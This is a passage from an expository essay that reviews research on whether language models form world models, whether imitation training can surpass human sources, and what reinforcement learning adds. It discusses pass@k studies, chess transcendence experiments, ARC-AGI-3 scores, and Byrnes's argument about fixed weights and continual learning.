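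The test relies on inductive bias, which is how a learner generalises from a few examples. A network that represents orbits in terms of masses, distances and velocities should need little extra training to predict any simple quantity that depends on them. So the researchers trained the network further on some known forces, had it predict the rest, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance. A simple method recovered Newton's law every time when it was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

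A good objection to this experiment is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A network that predicts positions therefore doesn't need to represent that mass, but the force can't be calculated without it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. When searching for a formula, they gave the network two known forces from every system, which is enough to fix the part of the formula that depends on mass. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. That network implied a force that shrank exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

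Still, the network had an excellent model of orbits. It lacked a usable model of what causes them, which is roughly where astronomy stood after Kepler. A model of the causes matters for "what if" questions, such as what would happen if another star passed close by.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network stopped there and, judging by its title, proposes inductive biases as the remedy. Earlier work by Lemos and others, cited by Vafa and colleagues, supports this. Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network, which recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. The data evidently contained enough information, but a general-purpose network didn't extract it.

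In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining times were poor, though all three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. The experiment covered only five solar systems and models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

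### Orderly and disorderly internals

A network can also produce exactly the right output from badly organised parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second in the usual way to reproduce the finished skull.

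The two skulls look identical. Each internal neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its image, and the methods had little in common. The bred network came close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and separate concepts don't interfere. The trained network had a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the information for one concept is split into disconnected pieces. A model might, for example, do arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems, so improving one wouldn't improve the other. "Entangled" means that unrelated things change together, as when adjusting the hair colour in a portrait also changes the leaves in the background. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, they could control the image's features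 far better in the more orderly networks.

They suggest that large language models have the same disorder, and that it does the most harm where training data are sparse. This is a hypothesis, and an image network with a handful of neurons is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights. They also don't claim that ordinary training always produces the disorder. Still, one would expect to find a fractured representation in a network that applies a different law of gravity to each sample of solar systems.

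### Whether different models arrive at the same picture

If text can teach a network how the world is arranged, a network trained on text and one trained on images should arrange things in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks of every kind are converging on a shared representation of reality. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they listed the ten others whose images a vision model placed closest and the ten whose captions a language model placed closest. The score was the average share of pictures that the two lists had in common, and it was higher for more capable language models.

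Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far more pictures. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pictures to 0.008 when the neighbours could come from 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car, because nothing is closer. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so the models disagree about which cars are most alike. They still agree about which things are cars, since the score stayed stable when the researchers let the list of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of its size.

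*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) correctly objects that part of the collapse is an effect of scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much harder test than ten out of 1,024. But scale can't explain all of it, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way. Short captions also explain only part of the collapse. Longer descriptions brought the two kinds of model closer together, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words.

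It is less settled whether language models still come to agree more closely with vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models and found that recent gains on reasoning benchmarks no longer brought closer agreement. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both teams find that a text model and an image model agree much less than two models of the same kind.

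The coarse agreement is still impressive, because one of the models has never processed an image. But it could arise because people chose both what to photograph and what to write about, rather than because the models are converging on reality.

### What a model can put into words

Most of these experiments used small, purpose-built networks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied how Anthropic's Claude represents the concepts it can talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a pattern of activations causally affects the model's later output, on average across many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens identifies the concepts the model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. Dehaene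 and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate it in a band of intermediate layers.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its contents widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing stays automatic. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. Whether this has anything to do with consciousness is a separate question. The finding suggests that a large model may contain information about the world that it can't readily report or reason with. This could be one reason models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, though nobody has shown that it is. The lens can show that a concept is ready for use, but not whether the concept is accurate.

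### A theorem about agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a particular kind of system must contain a world model, no matter how its developers trained it. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each action, in each situation, is to lead to each next situation.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of situations, the agent can see all of it, its rules never change, and every situation is reachable from every other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from. It must also be competent at a wide range of goals, including goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order. Competent means that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, so $\delta = 0.1$ allows it to fall 10% short. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then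 recover each true probability *P* with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. For example, one goal might be for a door to open on more than 30 of 50 pushes, and the other for it to open on 30 or fewer. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal, so its choice reveals something about how often the door opens. Repeating the choice with different thresholds gives a more precise estimate.

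With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimated probability of an event that happens half the time is off by at most 0.105, which is accurate enough to be useful. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the limit is 0.021, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened or were three times as common. Halving the error takes goals about four times as long. The theorem therefore guarantees a good model only of common events, and a competent agent may be badly wrong about rare ones.

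Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. In a simulation with 20 situations and five actions, they showed that the method for recovering a world model can work even on agents that break the assumptions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

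The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that has only been pretrained, because such a model predicts text and pursues no goals. Models also trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks are closer to the agents the theorem describes, but they work in a world that is neither finite nor fully visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses limited visibility. The theorem also applies only to agents that are competent across many goals. A network that gets lost after one detour in a hundred turns doesn't meet that condition, so its incoherent map isn't a counterexample.

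### How much prediction yields

Prediction training rewards a network for representing whatever affects the next token often enough to change the average loss. In another Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. Many of the boards contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a mistaken board were often exactly those on the true one. The networks had represented enough of the board to choose a legal move, but often not all of it.

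That partial knowledge was still very useful. A network first trained to predict moves, which didn't require counting discs, later learned to judge which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6% accuracy. The same network without that earlier training reached 75.4%.

Prediction does produce world models that transfer to some new tasks. These models are weakest where the data are thin and where the text can be predicted without the missing fact. Language follows this pattern too. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that language models agree more closely with one another about common words than about rare ones. Current models train on far more varied data than the networks in these experiments did, and many also practise long tasks by trial and error, which should fill in some of the gaps. Ordinary use is a poor way to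 find the remaining gaps, since the taxi networks gave nearly perfect directions until someone forced a wrong turn.

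## Whether a copy can surpass the people it was trained on

A model that has learned much about the world from text might still use that knowledge no better than the people who wrote the text. The argument for this limit is that training pushes a model towards writing what its sources would have written. A perfect copy would have the same statistics as its sources, including their mistakes, so it would perform only as well as they do.

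Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for an idealised case. Suppose that *k* people answer questions, and that each question in the training data went to one of them at random. Write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. The model with the lowest possible loss gives each answer its average probability:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

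If every answer earns a score, a model that perfectly copies a group of people has an expected score equal to the group's average, which can't exceed the highest individual score. For example, if three people get 60%, 70% and 80% of the questions right, the model is expected to get 70%, less than the best of them.

The proof holds only under conditions that real systems don't meet. The model must choose its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned, and it must face only the kinds of question that people have already answered. Everyone must be equally likely to write about every subject, and there must be no further training after copying. Without these conditions, a model can sometimes outperform all of its sources.

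### Predicting and imitating

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. The opposite intuition is part of the ceiling's appeal. For example, each line of a web page might list the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, smaller one first. Someone can write a line by multiplying 83 and 97 and typing "8051, 83, 97". A model reading from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer's computer can still multiply them instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The product determines the rest of the line, so the entropy of that part is zero and all the loss there is divergence, which a better model could in principle remove.

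Ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper only had to run their experiment and record the results, whereas a predictor has to guess how it came out. Even human error can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who works out which mistakes her character would make, without having to be prone to them herself.

But training doesn't necessarily reach a hard target. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't factor large products, and their average loss would barely improve if they could, because such lists are so rare. His claim that prediction is harder than "being an actual human" drew objections. One commenter beneath *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that the tasks people face also leave room for better-than-human performance. Even a defender of the post grants that we can't infer much from the lowest possible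 loss about the loss a particular system will reach. The defender reads the post as claiming only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That claim is correct, so training on human text doesn't by definition limit a model to human ability.

A model's writing can also be worse than its ability. A model that accurately continues a weak student's essay will write a weak essay. To be more useful than its sources, it has to do something other than reproduce them.

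### Pooling many people's judgement

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216$$

If three advisers each err independently 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With five such advisers, the figure falls to 16.3%. There is no gain if all the advisers learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, because the majority is then also wrong 30% of the time. Voting increases the error rate on questions that most people get wrong. If three independent advisers are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

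A language model trained on many such advisers learns to give the right answer a probability of about 70%, because about 70% of them give that answer. If it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, it errs as often as one adviser does, but if it always picks the most probable answer, it gives the majority's answer. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which turns each probability *p* into one proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises a 70% answer to 84% and 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%.

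Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three models, each with 50 million weights, on games from the website Lichess between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results.

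The models trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was 0.001, better than any player in their training data. They didn't surpass those players at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its sources even at low temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. One would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from person to person. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players differ less. The variety of moves in common positions did fall as the rating cap rose, but with only three models, this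 explanation is still a hypothesis. They also warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

People often share misconceptions, and voting can't correct those. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two other ways a model can outdo its sources. One depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, either of them alone would get 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copied the text faithfully would get 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, without any change in temperature.

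Abreu and colleagues tested such effects by inventing a large set of facts about fictional people and places, giving simulated experts different parts of it, and training a small language model on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about their own speciality. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly.

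The remaining route is to combine facts that no single person knew together. One expert might know where someone was born, and another might know who governs that town. Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-weight model questions that needed two such facts from different experts. It got 34% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It got more than 60% right when it could write down the intermediate fact first, because this turned one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones.

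These experiments explain how a chatbot can know more law than a cryptographer and more cryptography than a lawyer. They don't explain how it could gain skills that none of its sources had, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

### Reward and search

The best-known machines to acquire such skills play board games. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It started with a network that learned to copy strong human players by predicting their moves. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, with winning as the reward.

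Its successor AlphaZero was given the rules but no human games to copy, and it began by playing at random. In any position, its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used those suggestions to look ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the final result, which made the next search better. No step in this loop uses human play, so human skill can't limit it. AlphaZero went on to beat Stockfish, the program that chess grandmasters train against, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

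AlphaGo showed that a system can start by copying people and then surpass them, and AlphaZero showed that copying was unnecessary in board games. Several new companies hope to avoid it in other fields too. But a board game has exact rules, a definite winner and an opponent who is always available at the right strength. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves. Developers therefore start from a model pretrained on human text.

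Starting from a pretrained model may also hold the model back. Most attempts that stray far from what the pretrained model would write are nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning tends to strengthen solutions the model already produces. If that is all it does, the model is still limited by the human text it learned to copy.

### The dispute over pass@k

Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@*k* for a large *k* indicates which problems it can solve at all. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers make *n* attempts at each problem, count the number *c* that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts would include a success:

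$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten attempts succeed, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. They then average this over all the problems.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
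|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than before. The same pattern appeared in other models and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model before reinforcement learning solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

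Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school-level problems that one base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In their comparison, training a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve, unlike reinforcement learning, and it solved more problems at every *k*.

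Several later studies support this account for ordinary training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained only 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) links such losses to problems the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts are most useful.

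However, a falling total doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued practice on problems that the model can already solve, which makes its attempts more alike. The same training also made it possible for the model to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 initial attempts. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Yue and colleagues' figures also fit the idea of overtraining. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on problems it hadn't practiced on.

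In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of a new ability. They adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, and invented a programming notation for it that could not have appeared in any model's training data. In one family of puzzles, a model with four billion weights had to write a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. It solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

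Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing because every attempt failed, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Once this had produced a few correct programs, they switched back to rewarding complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps, but then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. On a different task, simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised. They still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising that certain starting conditions produce a repeating path.

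Success of this kind seems to depend on some guidance. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models on problems that their base versions couldn't solve, and found that after ordinary reinforcement learning they solved only a modest share, even with 1,024 attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas standard training lowered it by 0.5. But before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to about 20 hard problems, so part of the gain may come from imitation.

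Researchers have also compared models before and after reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training mainly teaches a model how to set out its answers, while longer training can bring modest improvements in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the gain to a small number of words where the trained model chooses differently. Putting those choices into the base model's answers reproduced most of the improvement, but exaggerating the base model's own preferences didn't do so consistently. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that training changed what a model wrote without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These results can all be true, since a few better choices in a long solution may be enough to make it correct.

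Much of the dispute is about how rare a success must be before we call the ability new. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time, so failing them doesn't show that the problem was out of reach. But Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any proof. Nobody would credit a random typist with mathematical ability, so turning a hopelessly rare success into a dependable one arguably counts as adding an ability.

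Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. A model can therefore start finishing long tasks without learning any new kind of step. The pass@*k* experiments used short problems and fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence of how far the much larger training runs at the leading companies can go.

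### The record in mathematics

The leading companies' systems have gone furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

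The problems in Tier 4 have known answers, so a model can solve them all without discovering anything new. But its score does show that one system can now answer questions from many specialised fields, which few individual mathematicians could do. Pooling many people's knowledge might explain much of that breadth, but it hardly explains the long calculations, which have to be right from beginning to end.

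Open problems are a harder test. Epoch AI tested AI on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget, and it solved two. AI can therefore sometimes solve problems that were still open, but the 66 failures are as informative as the two solutions, because announcements of individual successes rarely include the number of failures.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For these, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is interesting. The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that results without such a proof could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems yet.

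### Old concepts in new combinations

One objection is that these successes are real but not truly original. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but still has holes. He argues that a trained model can only recombine what it has stored, because its weights are fixed, so it needs a separate system that manipulates concepts explicitly. His company sells such a system, so he has a financial interest in this view.

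However, fixed weights can't be what stops a model from surpassing the people it was trained on. A short program could list every possible formal proof in order of length and check each one. Without ever changing, it would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof in its system, including those that no person has thought of. The program is useless in practice because the list is far too long. A fixed model also has to find good combinations among an enormous number of bad ones, but training can make it much better at finding them.

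A result can also go beyond what people knew without containing a new concept. Mathematicians often prove theorems by combining familiar methods in a way that nobody had tried. If a model does the same with a problem that people had failed to solve, it has surpassed them on that problem. Cao's objection is stronger as a claim about inventing concepts, such as entropy, because in none of the results above did a model invent one.

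It is also hard to establish whether a model's idea is original. Unreasonable Labs says that its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet by borrowing the structure of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task and got something that looked similar to them, and scientists had been publishing work on such structures for decades. Anyone who calls a model's idea old should be able to point to a source, but showing that it is new requires ruling out a source anywhere in trillions of words of training text.

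The Qwen experiment gives a rough idea of how much imitation and reward each contribute. Before any reinforcement learning, the model could produce a correct answer to 67% of the practice problems, given 256 attempts at each and a program to recognise the right answer. Pretraining had supplied the vocabulary, the methods and a small chance of success. Reward then raised the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 42% on the practice problems, and from 10% to 28% on new ones. We don't know how much imitation and reward each contributed to GPT-6 Astra.

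Whatever the shares are, they will differ between fields. Reward and search work well in mathematics because a program can check a number or a formal proof. Transformer notes that models still struggle in open-ended situations, where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward. A model that advises on foreign policy or judges a novel has no such checker, and pooling human opinion will preserve any mistake that most people make.

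## Whether a copy can learn new concepts as people do

The mathematical results of 2026 used concepts that people had already invented and explained in the training text. People can also learn a concept that is new to them, sometimes from a handful of examples, and build on it for the rest of their lives. A statistical copy might reproduce what people know but lack this ability.

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine (2025) argues that a simple training procedure gave language models many humanlike abilities by copying the results of human learning. He describes training on text as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Children have to work out from what they see and touch that the world contains solid objects, causes and other people's intentions. Adults take all this for granted when they write, so a model that learns to predict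 their text picks up the concepts without needing the procedure that first produced them. On this account, the models' abilities don't show that the mind gets its own by a similar procedure.

Levine thinks this explains why models trained to predict video haven't matched the results of models trained on text. Video shows the physical world more directly, but nobody has sorted it into concepts beforehand. The comparison is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, because video is also far more expensive to train on. His account also allows that a model could partly copy how people learn, since people write a lot about how they solve problems and correct their mistakes.

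### Imitation and innovation

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) made a related distinction between imitation, which passes knowledge from one person to another, and innovation, which gets new knowledge from contact with the world. A culture that only imitated would never have anything new to pass on. The paper describes language models as a cultural technology, like print or libraries, that makes imitation much more effective.

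They tested the distinction with everyday objects. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without the usual cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, a plant pot, and a succulent. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but it doesn't help. The pot looks nothing like a sleeve but would protect the hand, and the succulent is irrelevant. In the imitation version of the task, participants chose the object that went best with the sleeve.

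The 42 children, aged three to seven, gave the expected answer 88.4% of the time in the imitation task and chose the useful object 85.2% of the time in the innovation task. The 30 adults scored 84.9% and 95.7%. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at identifying which objects belonged together. They were much worse at finding a useful substitute and tended to choose the coffee lid again.

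Another experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The machine sometimes needs only one blicket and sometimes a combination, so a child has to discover the type of rule as well as the right blocks. The name and the machine were invented for the purpose, so remembered facts were useless. Even four-year-olds worked it out by trying things. Several language models struggled to identify the blickets when the researchers described the children's trials to them in words.

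The models could not choose their own trials, so the blicket result is evidence of weak inference rather than poor exploration. The children also did the task on a screen, while the models had only a description. Yiu and colleagues added a cautious "yet" to their title and kept it in the published version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023).

### Unfamiliar games

The models in those experiments are now three years old. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts current models in a position much more like the children's. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and what each new level adds. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low. People can solve all of the games.

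According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at release, 0.50%. The foundation later measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got its score on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its chosen action and manages the record of earlier play.

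On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The increase from 0.50% in March reflects both a better model and better software around it. The same model produced both September scores, so the extra 37 points came from the software. The 99.9% is a valid result for the combined system, and it suggests that a model with fixed weights depends heavily on having the right parts of its experience in its input.

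These scores weaken any general claim that language models can't discover how an unfamiliar system works. OpenAI discloses too little about Astra's training for outsiders to judge how much the scores depend on practice with similar games. The games are also small enough for a person to learn in one sitting, whereas learning a profession takes years.

### Byrnes's argument about fixed weights

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued that imitation can't give a model an ability people have, which he calls "real" continual learning. It means gaining new ways of thinking about the world, rather than just keeping track of more information, with each idea building on earlier ones and nobody demonstrating them. AlphaZero did this when it went from random play to mastery, as did the human species when it developed language, mathematics and science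 without a teacher. Byrnes says that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

His argument has these steps:

1. When people learn a subject, the connections in their brains change over a very large number of steps, and each step starts from what the earlier ones achieved.
2. A trained imitator has fixed weights. While it is in use, only its activations and the text in its input change.
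3. Imitation training finds the closest match to the learner among the computations that a network with fixed weights can perform. Running a different large learning algorithm for millions of steps isn't realistically one of them.
4. The only practical way to find out what such an algorithm would learn in millions of steps is to run it, changing its weights as it goes.
5. A trained imitator can therefore copy what a learner does at a given time, but not the process by which the learner keeps improving.

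Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it plays. Suppose a network of the kind used in language models is trained on a million steps of this play to predict the program's moves. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes expects that over the next ten million moves the original program would keep finding better strategies but the network wouldn't.

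The argument depends on step 3, which is a judgement about what is practical, not a theorem. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator that considered every possible program would find the learner's algorithm and run it. No real computer could carry out that search. But step 3 also sets a strict standard, because a copy that reached similar conclusions by a shorter method might be just as useful.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

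Byrnes often illustrates the claim with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. After training the model, they put several linear algebra textbooks into its input and ask it to answer hard questions the books don't cover and to develop the ideas further. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix *A*, for example, is a non-zero vector *v* for which

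$$Av = \lambda v$$

where *λ* is a number. With

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Av = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

*λ* is 3, and the matrix stretches *v* without turning it. A student who has practised multiplying matrices can see this at a glance, but for a reader who has never seen a matrix, the definition only replaces one meaningless word with another.

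The student gets past this because studying changes her brain. By the time she reaches eigenvectors, matrix multiplication has become automatic, so she can concentrate on the new idea. The model's weights stay the same however many pages it processes. Byrnes argues that for each token it produces, the model has to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, all in a single pass through its layers. A network with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps per token, which he thinks is too few for many new concepts that build on one another.

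Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges, so he relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models can only use concepts that their training covered. Models are more likely to fail in private codebases full of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas, and mathematicians seem to agree that models haven't yet come up with useful new concepts. These observations fit his theory but have other explanations. Training data also supplies facts and practice, and a private codebase may be hard simply because it is large and badly documented.

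Researchers could test whether a model can learn new concepts by using one trained only on old text, such as Talkie. Linear algebra would be a poor subject, because much of the field dates from the nineteenth century, but computer programming or molecular biology might work. Researchers could put a modern textbook in the model's input, train a second copy of the model on the same textbook, and ask both copies questions that the book doesn't answer. If the retrained copy did much better, changing the weights would have contributed something that reading the book couldn't. If both failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because far less old text than modern text exists and such a model starts out weak. A success could also be misleading if a few modern passages, such as an editor's introduction to a reprint, had been left in the training data by mistake.

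Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He accepts research suggesting that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, perhaps enough to match what a person learns in a minute. He thinks a model can imitate someone who has spent a month on introductory category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, because the training text covers it. He expects that somebody will eventually build a machine with real continual learning, using code that changes its weights. He also believes that reinforcement learning can't teach a network with fixed weights to learn in this way either. That belief matters more for current systems, which no longer rely on imitation alone.

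### Notes, stored activations and retraining

Readers of the argument replied that a model can write notes. The text can carry results from its last layers back to its first layers when it produces the next token. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do up to a million steps in series, so it is no longer limited to 100.

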